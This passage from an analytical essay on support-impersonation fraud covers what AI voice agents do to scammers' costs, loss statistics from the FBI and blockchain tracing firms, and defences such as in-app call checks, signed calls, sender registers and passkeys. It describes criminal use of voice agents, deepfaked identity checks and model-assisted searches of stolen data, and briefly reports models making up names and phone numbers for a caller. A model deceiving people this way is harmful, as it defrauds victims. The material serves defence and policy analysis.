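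Estimates of the networks' size depend heavily on which wallets analysts count. TRM put the Chinese networks' volume at over $100 billion, about six times the figure from its rival Chainalysis, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets*.

### What launderers charge

The fees vary with the kind of dirty money. Mehta's 10% is the clearest figure for crypto stolen from people by phone. Chainalysis reports that buyers of tainted crypto sometimes pay 10–20% below the market rate, which reduces the thief's share.

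Drug traffickers now pay much less to launder cash. An indictment quoted in Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Issues Advisory Highlighting Nexus Between Chinese Money Laundering Networks* puts the fee for American drug cash at 0.5% to 2% with Chinese networks, compared with 5% to 10% or more with traditional launderers. One reason is that wealthy people in China want to get money abroad despite their government's limits on moving it, so the cash has ready buyers. Competition among the networks may lower a crypto thief's fees, but the drug-cash rate doesn't predict them, because he wants to obtain cash and traffickers want to get rid of it.

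In the case KrebsOnSecurity described, a thief who rented fake web pages paid their owner 10% of each theft. If he sold the coins 20% below the market rate and paid another 10% to get cash, he would keep 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%. This is close to the 60% assumed in the invented campaign. Both figures are before deducting a caller's share.

Members of these crews also often steal the loot from their partners, and KrebsOnSecurity found that the groups usually break up within weeks as a result. These thefts lower the average k, the share the criminal keeps, although price lists don't include them.

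### Where the savings from cheap conversation go

The criminal may use his savings on conversation to pay more for leads and contact attempts. The profit equation implies that the most he can pay per contact (the lead plus the attempt to reach that person) without losing money is e × (yield − h). The table shows this limit for the invented campaign and for the same campaign with the average Brooklyn loss.

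| | Human caller, $5 | Voice agent, $0.50 | Free conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss of $2,000 | $0.35 | $0.58 | $0.60 |
| Average loss of $160,000 | $47.75 | $47.98 | $48.00 |

A gang that switches to a voice agent can pay up to 64% more for an ordinary contact. If several gangs want the same list, the seller can raise the price until he has taken most of the saving. Criminals who control phone numbers that still get through to people can similarly raise their prices, as can launderers who reliably pay out.

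The limit hardly changes for rich targets, but the price of their records could still rise. Only crews with convincing callers could make good use of the Coinbase data, so if voice agents persuade as well as those callers did, more gangs will bid for the next leak.

The same arithmetic shows which defences do the most damage. With ten-minute agent calls, the invented campaign makes a profit of $3,750. Wasting the agent's time until every call takes twice as long reduces that profit by $250. Doubling the cost of each contact, for example by blocking the criminal's numbers sooner, reduces it by $2,000, and halving the share he keeps reduces it by $3,000. When people held the conversations, doubling the length of the calls would have cost him $2,500, more than the whole $1,500 profit.

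Companies can also reduce the supply of good leads by limiting which customer data support agents can see. An agent who can't see a customer's balance has less to sell. Letting him open only the account he is working on keeps him from photographing 200 accounts in a day unless he has that many requests to handle.

### Whether models cut these costs too

Language models can sort leaked data, but that work was already cheap. If a clerk paid $10 an hour took one minute to type out each of 69,000 photographed accounts, the work would cost $11,500, less than 0.1% of the $13.8 million that the photos would have cost at $200 each. The autodoxers could rank targets by wealth without a language model. The crypto thief whose files Rapid7 recovered used a coding assistant to help sort phone numbers, which probably saved him the cost of a programmer.

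Models may help criminals more when the data is messy. The thieves who stole from Cuban found seed phrases in an old email he had sent himself, and he assumed they had searched his mailbox for keywords. A model can read the whole mailbox and find a seed phrase, a bank statement or the name of a family accountant without a list of keywords. This would raise V for a victim whose account the criminal has already entered.

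Voice agents could also help criminals steal new customer data. The makers of the fake web pages in the KrebsOnSecurity case were linked to calls aimed at staff of Coinbase, Binance and the US Federal Communications Commission. A caller who can impersonate customer support can also try to impersonate the IT department, and the role-play in which people gave passwords to an automated "IT specialist" suggests that some employees would comply. One successful call could yield thousands of leads, so the calls would be profitable even if few succeeded. I expect models to lower the cost of data more by helping criminals steal it than by helping them sort it.

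Language models make the text used to reach victims nearly free, including the pages that put fake support numbers into search results. This helps the criminal only until search and phone companies react, and he still needs a working phone number. Better emails raise e, but the filters that block mass mailings check the sender as well as the wording.

Some cash-out costs are falling too. An exchange usually checks a new customer's identity, often by asking for a live video of the customer's face. According to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*, an AI-made fake costs about $20, takes half an hour to make, and passes standard checks 58% of the time. If every attempt had that chance of success, a verified account would cost about $34 on average. These accounts could replace some of those that people rent out in their own names, though an exchange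 can still freeze an account once stolen money arrives.

A model may also raise k by reducing the number of partners. An agent that talks to the victim and empties the account takes no share of the money and can't run off with it. Launderers are harder to replace, at least for thieves who want cash, which Mehta often delivered in person.

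## What the loss figures show about AI

If voice agents have made support fraud cheaper, complaints should rise quickly while the average loss rises slowly or falls. A gang that pays 50 cents for a conversation instead of $5 can call more people, including people with small balances. Losses have grown a great deal since 2023, but only part of the growth fits this pattern, and nobody who publishes the figures can reliably separate the frauds that used AI from the ones that didn't.

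### The FBI's count of support fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* has a category that nearly matches support impersonation: criminals who pose as technical or customer support. In 2025 the category had 47,794 complaints and $2.13 billion in losses. The 17,355 complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $1.23 billion of that, or about $71,000 per complaint, compared with about $30,000 for the rest. The cryptocurrency label covers any complaint that refers to virtual currency, so it includes people who first bought it because a caller told them to.

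These averages are poor estimates of V, the average loss of those who pay. Many complaints involve no loss, which pulls the average down. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) reports that only about 256,000 of the nearly 860,000 complaints of all kinds in 2024 involved a loss. The average among people who lost money was therefore about $65,000, whereas the FBI divides by every complaint and gets $19,372. But people who lose $290 to a fake repair service presumably seldom report it to the FBI, which pushes the average up.

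A small number of very large thefts also adds a lot to the total losses. In 2025, about 725 people reported that couriers had come to collect cash or gold, a method the FBI links to both support and government impersonation. They lost $311.8 million, an average of about $430,000 each. If all of them were victims of support fraud, they would account for 1.5% of support-fraud complaints and 15% of the losses. A voice agent can persuade a victim to buy gold, but a person still has to collect it.

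The category also misses some cases, because the FBI gives each complaint a single crime type. A complaint from a customer whose exchange account was emptied after a call might appear under "personal data breach", which had $939 million in crypto-related losses. Account takeover has no crime type of its own. The FBI's annual figure for it is about 4,700 complaints and $360 million in losses, but in a November 2025 warning the bureau had already reported more than 5,100 complaints and $262 million. The FBI notes that crime types and losses can change as its analysts review a complaint.

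### About one complaint in a hundred mentions AI

Of the 47,794 support-fraud complaints, 574 (1.2%) mentioned AI. Losses in those complaints came to $19.5 million, or 0.9% of all support-fraud losses.

Criminals almost certainly used AI in more cases than that. Victims can report only the AI use they noticed, and listeners in the study by Bhatti and colleagues did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. Victims also can't see whether a model sorted the stolen customer list or wrote the first email. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved.

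The 574 is only an approximate minimum, though, because the FBI's label covers any complaint that mentions AI, even if AI played no part in the scam. TRM Labs, a company that traces crypto payments, found in *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) that mentions of AI in scam reports had grown about 25-fold since 2022, while mentions in which AI was part of the scam had grown only about 13-fold. The remaining growth came from victims who had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT to look into a scam they had already encountered.

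Other complaints mention AI because the criminal claimed to be selling it. TRM found that 17% of crypto scams with a working website claim to offer AI products, such as automatic trading programs. Support impersonators don't sell such products, which may be why 6% of investment-fraud complaints to the FBI mention AI, five times the share for support fraud.

It is tempting to multiply the 1.2% by some factor to get the true share. Let p be the share of support frauds that use AI, r the chance that a victim of such a fraud mentions it, and f the chance that a victim of an ordinary fraud mentions AI anyway. The share of complaints that mention AI is then:

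m = p × r + (1 − p) × f

If m is 1.2% and f is zero, the true share depends on r, the proportion of AI victims who mention the AI. It is 2.4% if half of them do, 12% if a tenth do, and 60% if one in 50 does. If f is 1% and a tenth of AI victims mention it, the true share drops to about 2%. Nobody has measured r or f. The experiments don't give a value for r either, since 82% of the people in the 2024 phone study said afterwards that they had recognised the agent early on.

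The FBI's AI figures are also incomplete. It counted 22,364 AI-related complaints across all crimes, but its breakdown by crime type adds up to only 13,496. The published tables don't rule out the very unlikely possibility that all 8,868 missing complaints concerned support fraud, in which case AI would appear in 20% of support complaints and 5% of the losses.

Some groups scale up the reported totals. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* raises the FBI's $20.9 billion for 2025 to $148 billion and its $893 million for AI-related crime to $6.3 billion. Both estimates are about seven times the reported figure, which would be roughly right if only a seventh of losses were reported to the FBI. This may correct for victims who never report, but not for those who report without knowing that a machine called them. Because both totals are multiplied by the same factor,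 the share attributed to AI stays at 4%.

### Three years of complaints

The FBI's tables go back to 2023. The rows for people under 60 come from subtraction, and they include everyone who gave no age.

| Support fraud | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All ages:** complaints | 37,560 | 36,002 | 47,794 |
| Losses | $925 million | $1,465 million | $2,135 million |
| Loss per complaint | $24,600 | $40,700 | $44,700 |
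| **60 and over:** complaints | 17,696 | 16,777 | 21,334 |
| Losses | $590 million | $982 million | $1,041 million |
| Loss per complaint | $33,300 | $58,600 | $48,800 |
| **Under 60 or no age given:** complaints | 19,864 | 19,225 | 26,460 |
| Losses | $335 million | $482 million | $1,094 million |
| Loss per complaint | $16,900 | $25,100 | $41,300 |

Losses rose 58% in 2024 although complaints fell 4%, so criminals took much more from about the same number of people. That doesn't look like the effect of language models making conversations with victims cheaper. Better leads or richer targets would produce this pattern. Rising crypto prices would too, since bitcoin more than doubled in 2024 and the same stolen coins were worth more dollars.

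If language models make conversation cheaper for scammers, complaints should rise and the loss per complaint should fall. This happened among people over 60 in 2025, when complaints rose 27% and the loss per complaint fell 17%, so total losses rose only 6%. In the younger group, complaints rose 38% and the loss per complaint rose 65%, and this group accounts for about 90% of the year's increase in losses. Part of the difference between the groups may come from missing ages, because 7,453 complainants in 2025 gave no age. They lost $382 million in total, and some of them were surely over 60.

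The growth in losses doesn't match the timing of voice agents well. Losses among older people grew fastest in 2024, when Fang and colleagues' agent still failed in 16 of 25 runs with a cooperative victim. Finished products that criminals can rent came later. Group-IB's Mexican case started in October 2025, and Abnormal AI's report on ATHR appeared in April 2026. The timing fits text models better, because workers in scam compounds were already using ChatGPT every day by late 2024. Text models could have helped support scammers write emails and chat messages, but the FBI doesn't record which frauds took place in writing.

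Impersonation fraud was already growing before voice agents. The Federal Trade Commission, which collects fraud reports from American consumers, reported that losses to business and government impersonators topped $1.1 billion in 2023, more than three times the 2020 figure. A forecast that extended that growth would have predicted large increases in 2024 and 2025 without assuming any effect from voice agents.

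The 2025 rise in support fraud looks less unusual when compared with other crimes. Complaints of support fraud rose 33%, while complaints of identity theft rose 48% and complaints of credit card and check fraud rose 46%, though neither of those crimes requires a conversation. A common factor may have raised all three, such as more people knowing about the FBI's website. Complaints of government impersonation, which does depend on conversation, rose 87%. That is the best support in these tables for the idea that conversation became cheaper for scammers.

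The theft of Coinbase's customer records is another possible explanation, besides AI, for the crypto losses. The alleged sales of records began in September 2024, and Coinbase expected repairs and refunds to cost at least $180 million. Support-fraud losses of all kinds rose by $670 million in 2025. Nobody has published how many Coinbase victims complained to the FBI, but the leak of 69,000 customers' names could plausibly account for a noticeable part of the increase.

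Complaints may also understate AI's effect. Voice agents should add the most victims among people with a few hundred dollars to lose, who are probably the least likely to report. A real surge in small thefts might hardly show up in the FBI's data.

### Gangs that pay AI vendors

Blockchain records don't depend on victims coming forward. Chainalysis identifies scam wallets and adds up what they receive. According to its chapter on scams, which Asia Times reprinted in full, scammers received at least $14 billion in 2025. Chainalysis projects that the total will pass $17 billion as it identifies more wallets, because its annual estimates have grown by an average of 24% between one report and the next.

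The growth rate depends on which figures are compared. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $9.9 billion and later raised it to $12 billion. The $17 billion projection is 72% above the first figure and 42% above the second. Fortune (2026) put the growth at about 30%. The fairest comparison is between the two first counts, $9.9 billion and $14 billion, which gives a rise of 41%. Some revisions are much larger than the one for 2024. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's total for all illicit crypto in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year.

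The average scam payment rose from $782 to $2,764. If that average covers the same payments as the totals, the number of payments fell from roughly 15 million to 5 million. Impersonation scams grew by more than 1,400%, and the average payment to them grew by over 600%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* describes the 1,400% as growth in volume. The number of payments to these scams therefore only about doubled, since the money rose 15-fold and the payment size sevenfold.

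In Chainalysis's data, as in the FBI's data for 2024, scammers mostly took larger sums, whereas cheap conversation should have produced many more small thefts. The impersonation figure also covers more than fake support. One of the chapter's two main examples is the campaign of false texts about road tolls, and the other is the Brooklyn case, where the thieves had stolen customer data.

Chainalysis tries to measure the effect of AI directly. Many of the vendors who sell criminals face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models operate in Chinese on Telegram and take payment in crypto. Chainalysis counts a scam as AI-enabled if a wallet it has linked to the scam has paid a wallet it has linked to one of these vendors. These scams took in $3.2 million each on average, compared with $719,000 for the others. Their median daily revenue was $4,838, against $518, and they received 35.1 payments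 a day, against 3.89.

The method has two weaknesses, which would bias the measured gap in opposite directions. Chainalysis says that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, where it can't see the purchases. Some of the "others" are therefore AI users too, which would make the gap too small. Selection would make it too large, because a large gang with a budget and technical staff is more likely to buy AI tools than two people with a laptop, and would earn more even without them.

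The whole gap in earnings between gangs that pay AI vendors and gangs that don't could exist simply because large gangs are more likely to pay them. Suppose there are 100 large gangs that earn $5 million each and 900 small ones that earn $500,000 each, and that AI does nothing for any of them. If 60% of the large gangs and 5% of the small ones pay an AI vendor, the 105 buyers earn an average of $3.07 million and the other 895 gangs an average of $701,000. Both averages are within a few percent of Chainalysis's figures.

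Two details in the chapter suggest that selection explains much of the gap. Chainalysis made the same comparison for scams that bought phishing kits, which are ready-made fake websites, and found them 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams. For scams that bought social media accounts in bulk, the factor was 238. Some of the phishing kits probably cost under $500, according to the chapter. A kit that cheap cannot plausibly multiply a gang's income by 688, but buying one is a good sign that the gang runs a professional business. By the same measure, buying AI is a much weaker sign of professionalism.

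Dividing daily revenue by daily payments gives about $138 for the AI buyers and $133 for the rest. This is rough because it mixes a median with an average, but it suggests that AI buyers earned more because they received more payments, not because each victim paid more. Chainalysis reads the higher revenue as a sign that AI makes scams more persuasive. More payments of the same size could equally mean more victims per scammer, which AI might bring about, or more scammers.

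### A second tracing company sees a fall

TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report*, by contrast, estimates that scams took in about $35 billion in 2025, down from $38 billion, while AI-enabled scam activity rose by roughly 500%. TRM warns against reading the drop in losses as a real decline, because scams are often reported weeks or months late and most victims never report them. Some are embarrassed, some doubt the money can be recovered, and some don't know they have been robbed.

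AI could be helping scammers even though their total takings fell while AI use rose sixfold. Suppose AI users accounted for 2% of scam business in 2024 and 12% in 2025, and that AI raised their takings by half. The total would then be only about 5% higher than if AI use had not spread. An effect of that size would be too small to detect in TRM's figures, because its estimate of the total fell by 8% and $12 billion of the $35 billion comes from public complaints it has not verified.

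The two companies also disagree about the size of the whole business. TRM's total for 2025 is two and a half times what Chainalysis had observed. Both sell tracing software to governments and exchanges, and gain customers when crypto crime looks large and modern. TRM's August 2026 index is subtitled "How the rapid adoption of AI by criminals has driven a surge in scams", but the figures of $38 billion and $35 billion in its January report show no surge.

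That index has the most recent figures. By mid-August, reported losses to deepfake scams in 2026 were 263% above those for all of 2025. Reported losses to AI scams rose about 400-fold between the first and second quarters, but TRM Labs says a single very large report produced most of the increase and advises against taking the number literally. The deepfake figure calls for some caution for the same reason. It also covers imitations of particular people more than the generic voices that suit support fraud.

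The FBI's figures for 2026, which should appear in spring 2027, will be the first to cover a year in which criminals could rent a complete voice agent for all or nearly all of the year. If agents matter as much as the cost calculations suggest, complaints should rise sharply and the loss per complaint should fall in every age group, not only among people over 60.

### Data that would isolate the effect

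The simplest missing number is p, the share of fraud calls that a machine handles. Researchers could measure it without asking victims anything, by repeating the calls that Miramirkhani and colleagues made to scam numbers every few months and testing whether a person or a model answers. With 300 calls, an estimate of 10% would be accurate to within about 3.4 percentage points. The sample would cover only scams in which the victim makes the call, which is also where an agent that can answer at any hour is most useful.

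The FBI could also improve its complaint form by asking every victim of support fraud whether the contact came by phone or in writing, how long it lasted and how the impostor tried to prove his identity. Call length would be useful because victims can report it without knowing whether they spoke to an AI. Exchanges and banks could add their own records, which include many customers who ask for a refund but never file a complaint with the FBI.

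Chainalysis and TRM already hold much of the data needed to estimate how AI affects gangs' takings. They could follow each gang before and after its first payment to an AI vendor and compare the change with that of gangs that had been earning the same amount but bought no AI tools. This would remove the fixed differences between large and small gangs, but other changes could still distort the result, since a gang may buy AI tools in the same month that it hires more people. In testimony to the US Senate, Burns Koven (2026) of Chainalysis argued that blockchain data lets the government "measure the impact of a counterscam strategy", and the same before-and-after method would work for AI.

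Another test is to compare fraud across languages. Gangs have always found plenty of callers who speak English, but few who speak Danish or Slovene. If voice agents matter, support fraud by phone should grow faster in countries like Denmark and Slovenia than in the United States or Britain. Crypto prices couldn't explain the difference, because they would affect all of these countries at about the same time.

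The most direct evidence is on the criminals' own servers. ATHR, which uses both AI agents and human operators, keeps a record of each interaction. Police who seized such a system could compare how often AI agents and human operators obtained a login code from the same kind of target. This would give the ratio of s for models to s for people, which the laboratory studies can only approximate. Police could also see what each conversation cost and how many targets hung up.

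## Proving that a support contact is real

A customer who phones a bank has to prove who they are before anyone will discuss the account. When the bank phones the customer, it asks for the same proof, and the customer usually has no way to verify the bank's identity. Commsrisk, a website about fraud in the phone industry, describes agents who insist that they are not scammers, a claim that scammers can also make.

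Even careful companies ask customers to prove who they are without requiring the same of their agents. Coinbase's *Technical support and impersonation scams* explains that if a support call drops, the agent will ring back within five minutes and ask a security question to verify the customer again.

### Why proof given during the call fails

Some customers do ask for proof. When Spilker, the Coinbase customer, doubted his caller, the caller recited Spilker's transaction history. That would have been good evidence if no one besides Coinbase and Spilker had known it. Proof is useful only if a real agent is much more likely to have it than an impostor.

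Suppose that one in five callers who claim to be from an exchange is genuine, and that every genuine agent can recite the customer's last transaction. If one impostor in a hundred can also recite it, a caller who passes this test has a 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or 96%, probability of being genuine. After a leak, perhaps 80% of impostors can pass. The probability then drops to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 24%, barely above the 20% before the test. These figures are invented, but any leak of customer records weakens the test in this way.

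Other proofs are easier to fake. A voice agent can sound calm and professional for five cents a minute. In a test reported in *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), some models made up names and phone numbers when a buyer asked who they were. A callback number is worthless as proof if the caller supplies it. In September 2026, criminals in Singapore sent iMessages about a pending transaction, with a fake hotline for the bank DBS. According to *Apple iMessage phishing scams* (Ler, 2026), people who called it were told to give their card details and one-time codes "for verification purposes".

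Being transferred to a second person doesn't prove that a call is real either. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of SIMBA Staff* (2026) describes callers who pose as phone company employees and then transfer the victim to a supposed police officer or financial regulator. At least 59 people reported this in October 2026, with losses of at least S$1.3 million.

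The login codes in the Brooklyn case are a harder example. Anyone who starts a login on a company's real website can make the company text the customer a real code. The code shows only that somebody is trying to log in, not that the caller is from the company.

A customer needs a separate-channel check, which confirms the contact through a route that the person making contact does not control. The route has to be in place beforehand, like an app already on the phone or the number on the back of a bank card. It also has to show whether the contact really comes from the company, which a login code doesn't do.

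### How strong a check has to be

Checks that customers make during a call lower s, the share of engaged people who pay. Measures that stop calls and texts from arriving lower e, the share of contacts who engage, or raise a, the cost of each contact. The table shows how far s or e must fall, or a must rise, before the invented campaign starts to lose money.

| What the measure changes | Human callers, $5 a conversation | Voice agent, $0.50 a conversation |
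|---|---|---|
| Fewer engaged people pay (s) | 25% fewer | 63% fewer |
| Fewer contacts engage (e) | 43% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Each contact costs more (a) | 75% more | 188% more |

If a warning made one in three people who would otherwise pay hang up, the campaign would go from a $1,500 profit to a $500 loss with human callers. With a voice agent, it would still make $1,750. The warning is equally true in both cases, but cheaper calls can keep the fraud profitable despite it.

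Rich targets are even harder to protect this way. At the Brooklyn average loss and the same contact price, a check would have to stop more than 99% of the people who would otherwise pay, whether a person or a language model talked to them.

### Rules about what a company never does

The cheapest defence is a published promise. Monzo, a British app-based bank, tells customers that it will never call without arranging the call first in the app's chat. A customer who remembers this can treat any unexpected call as fake, but nothing appears on the phone to remind them. Few companies can make the same promise, because their fraud teams need to reach people quickly. Coinbase makes a small exception to this kind of promise when it calls back after a dropped call, which the customer has good reason to expect.

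Singapore's state pension fund, the Central Provident Fund Board, makes the narrower promise that its calls come only from one published number. A call from any other number is therefore fake, but a call that displays the right number may also be fake, because scammers can spoof it.

Rules about what support agents will never ask for are better than rules about calls. Coinbase's agents never ask customers to share a password or code, move funds, or install software. Monzo will never ask a customer to send money to a "safe account" or to ignore a fraud warning. A customer who knows these rules can refuse such a request without working out whether the caller is real, because a real agent would not make it.

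Companies weaken anti-fraud rules when their own procedures resemble the fraud. Police in Singapore tell the public that banks never ask for one-time codes over the phone. Yet OCBC (2025), one of the country's largest banks, described texted codes as one of the ways banks verify customers who call their hotlines. Those customers may type the code on the keypad instead of reading it out, but someone who has used a code during a real call will find a fake request for one less strange.

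All these rules lower s, but cheap conversation weakens them more than it weakens most other defences, because the customer has to recall the rule while frightened, and a voice agent can argue patiently or try again next month. Tony, who lost his savings from a Trezor wallet, had once known the safety rules well.

### Hanging up and calling back

The customer can also hang up, find the company's number in its app or on a bank card, and call it. This moves the conversation to a line the criminal doesn't control, and it works no matter how persuasive the caller is.

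Calling the company back fails for practical reasons. Commsrisk points out that it is inconvenient, that customers have to find the right number themselves, and that they may get stuck in a queue. A customer who searches the web may find one of the fake support numbers that criminals plant there. A frightened person who has waited 20 minutes on hold may well pick up when the first caller rings again.

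Criminals may also control the phone itself. AsiaOne's *'I won't let you contact DBS'* (2026) describes how criminals used malware to take over an older man's phone in Singapore. When his daughter tried to stop the theft, a message on the locked screen read "I won't let you contact DBS and fraud team". Calling back from a compromised phone is not an independent check, so it is safest to call back from a different phone.

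Customers who call a third-party helpline avoid the bank's queue. Singapore's ScamShield line takes 500 to 700 calls a day, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, and about 85% of its callers want to know whether something is a scam. Its operators presumably can't see whether a particular bank is phoning a particular customer, but they know the stories scammers usually tell.

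Companies could make calling back more normal by having their agents suggest it on every outgoing call. A real agent loses nothing by encouraging the customer to hang up, and customers would learn to distrust callers who object.

### Checking the call in the company's app

Monzo's *Making it clear when we're on a call with you* (2023) introduced a quicker check. During a call, the customer opens the Monzo app to see whether a Monzo employee is on the line. If nobody is, the app advises the customer to hang up and offers a button to report the call.

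Burner (2024) explains in *Battling Impersonation Scams* that Monzo's app can verify calls because Monzo built both the app and its phone system, so the phone system can send the app details of each call as it happens. A criminal can't change what the app shows. When the customer's phone is offline, the app shows that it can't verify the call, and Monzo advises the customer not to talk to anyone claiming to be from the bank until the connection returns.

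This check fails if the customer doesn't look at the app or believes the caller over it. In *Monzo call status*, a thread on the bank's customer forum, one person worried that a fraudster would explain the result away, perhaps by claiming that a secret investigation kept the call out of the app. Monzo's answer is another flat rule: anyone who says the status is broken is a fraudster. Another customer pointed out that a criminal could hang up while the victim makes the payment. The app would then show no call in progress, just as it would after a real call from Monzo. That customer suggested also showing when Monzo last called.

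Monzo received about 700 reports of suspected fraud a month through the feature, according to Burner. This shows that people use it, but not how much money it saved them, because some would have hung up anyway. A better test would compare the change in losses to fake Monzo staff after September 2023 with the change in losses to impostors of banks that had no such feature.

Other companies have since built similar checks. The exchange Crypto.com introduced one for iPhone users (The Upside, *Crypto.com iOS Call Verification Now Live*), and the Czech bank Fio banka lets customers check a caller in its app (Chvátal, *Volá vám skutečně pracovník Fio banky?*). In November 2026, the payment company Klarna launched its version worldwide (IT Finanzmagazin, *Klarna führt weltweite Anrufverifizierung gegen Telefonbetrug ein*, 2026). The same month, the Indonesian bank BCA added a feature against phone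 fraud to its two apps (Prayoga, *Cegah Penipuan Via Telepon, Bank Hadirkan Teknologi Deteksi Panggilan di Mobile Banking*, 2026).

Singapore's large banks plan to send customers an in-app notification when the bank calls. Customers won't have to remember to check whether a call is real, but they will have to notice when the notification is missing, which is hard during an alarming call. Android phones now hang up on some bank impostors automatically, according to *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026).

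OCBC is moving its calls with customers into its app, where both sides are already logged in. Retail customers have been able to call the bank this way since late 2025, and the bank aimed to start calling business customers through the app in the first half of 2026. OCBC says that customers who get an ordinary phone call in its name "will know to be extra cautious". A promise never to use the ordinary phone network would be stronger, because customers would not have to judge whether an ordinary call was real.

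In-app checks lower s. Language models help criminals explain the checks away more patiently, but they can't change what the app displays. However, the checks protect only customers of companies that offer them, and an impostor can claim to be from another organization. The fake SIMBA staff and officials in Singapore, for example, didn't need to imitate a bank.

### Signed calls, verified names and blocked numbers

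Phone companies can act before the customer picks up. Caller ID has never proved who is calling, because the network traditionally displayed whatever number the caller's equipment supplied.

STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of technical standards that large American phone companies have had to use since 2021, adds a cryptographic signature to each call. The process has several steps:

1. The caller's phone company attaches a signed statement to the call with one of three grades. An A means that it knows the customer and knows that the customer may use this number. A B means that it knows only the customer, and a C means that it merely passed the call on, for example from abroad.
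2. The company at the other end checks the signature against a public certificate.
3. The receiving phone may then show a tick or the word "verified", or the phone company may block or label the call.

The signature can get lost when a call crosses older parts of the network, and many calls from abroad are never signed. The larger weakness is that an A grade shows only that the caller has the right to use the number, so a criminal who rents a number through a shell company can get an A.

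With verified caller names, a business registers its name and sometimes its logo, which appear on the customer's screen when the business calls. This works only if someone vets the business properly and the customer becomes suspicious when a caller claims to be from the bank but the verified name doesn't appear.

Blocking spoofed calls is blunter and requires nothing from the customer. A call that arrives from abroad but shows a domestic landline number is almost certainly spoofed, so a phone company can drop it. Calls that show a domestic mobile number are harder to judge, because the caller may be a real customer travelling abroad.

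Singapore's phone companies blocked more than 260 million potential scam calls in 2025, and over 1.1 million subscribers have chosen to block all calls from abroad. Scam cases that began with a phone call fell by 18.7% that year, but scams of all kinds fell by 27.6%, so the share that began with a call rose from about 13% to 15%.

One reason is that criminals obtained real local numbers. The police brief describes scammers getting SIM cards through shell companies and people paid to register them. The police disrupted more than 105,000 scam-related mobile lines in 2025, more than double the year before. Callers also switch to types of numbers that people don't yet distrust. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Government Officials Impersonation Scams Involving Telephone Numbers* (2026) reports at least 12 cases since May 2026 in which fake officials called from eight-digit numbers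 starting with 3, with losses of about S$274,000.

These measures raise a and lower e. Cheaper conversations leave the criminal more money to spend on phone numbers, as the table shows, but they don't make more numbers available. A voice agent that makes 30 calls at once may use numbers up faster, since phone companies look for suspicious calling patterns.

### Singapore's register of text senders

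Texts have a similar weakness. A company can send them under a name instead of a number, and without controls, anyone else can use the same name. The customer's phone may then put a fake text in the same thread as the company's real ones.

In March 2022 Singapore set up a register of the sender names that organisations use for text messages. Phone companies block texts that use a registered name without permission. Since 31 January 2023 every organisation that sends texts under a name has had to register, and texts from unregistered names carry the label "Likely-SCAM".

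The usual evidence for the register is a figure from the telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), whose *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023) reports that scams through texts fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. This overstates the early effect because the starting quarter was unusually bad. IMDA had brought the launch forward because of a surge in text scams (IMDA, 2022). Texts accounted for about 10% of scam reports in 2021 and 8% in the second quarter of 2022. Applying these shares to the police totals for those years gives about 600 text scams in an average quarter of 2021 and about 630 in the spring of 2022, so by that estimate the register had only brought the number back to normal.

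The banks were changing their own texts at the same time. Rahmat Lim's *MAS and ABS announce measures to bolster digital banking security*, a law firm's note, lists the measures Singapore's banks had to take within two weeks in early 2022. They had to remove clickable links from emails and texts to retail customers, so customers could treat any bank text with a link as fake. They also had to set the default threshold for transfer alerts at S$100 or lower and delay the activation of new security tokens by at least 12 hours. Nobody can separate the effect of these changes from that of the register.

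Over the longer term, the number of scam cases in Singapore that began with a text fell from roughly 2,400 in 2021 to 450 in 2025, even though total cases rose by more than half, to 37,308. Compulsory registration of sender names probably did more to reduce these scams than the voluntary version. The government's own sender name, "gov.sg", has been used for 289 million texts, none of them a known scam.

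The fraud moved elsewhere, and cases of criminals impersonating officials rose by 123.6% in 2025, to 3,363, with losses of S$242.9 million. OCBC notes that these cases commonly involve fake bank staff as well. The register doesn't cover iMessage or Google Messages, whose messages appear beside ordinary texts and look much the same. By November 2025 the police had seen more than 120 cases of criminals using these services to pose as the post office, and they ordered Apple and Google to stop accounts from imitating government names (MHA's *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025)).

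That order didn't cover private companies, and scammers imitated them next. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Exploitation Of Apple Imessage By Scammers* (2026) reports that officers had disrupted more than 30,000 iMessage accounts since June 2026. Messages from fake courier companies had cost victims about S$2.2 million. The fake DBS messages followed two weeks later.

Total scams still fell, so criminals did not replace everything they lost. *Scams remain top crime in Singapore despite continued drop in cases* (Lim, 2026) reports 16,821 cases in the first half of 2026, down 14.4% from a year earlier. Online platforms were the first point of contact in 89% of them, up from 84.1% in 2025, according to *eCommerce scams surge in SG* (Marketing-Interactive, 2026).

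A sender register lowers e by removing the most convincing kind of first message. Language models can write a better text, but they can't put a registered name on it, so they don't weaken the register itself.

### Logins with no code to read out

A passkey lets customers log in without anything they could read out to a criminal. The customer's device creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private one and gives the company the public one. At each login, the company sends a new random number, the customer unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key. The company checks the signature with the public key.

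The browser also ties the passkey to the website that created it, so a customer's Coinbase passkey doesn't work on a copy of the site, even if the customer is fooled. Hardware keys, which are small plug-in devices, work in much the same way, and Coinbase recommends them as the best second check.

In July 2024, Singapore's banks announced that customers with a digital token, a security feature activated in the bank's app, would no longer use one-time codes to log in (Association of Banks in Singapore, *Banks in Singapore to strengthen resilience against phishing scams*, 2024). DBS's *Making your digibank online login more resistant to phishing scams* explains that criminals would now need the customer's actual phone.

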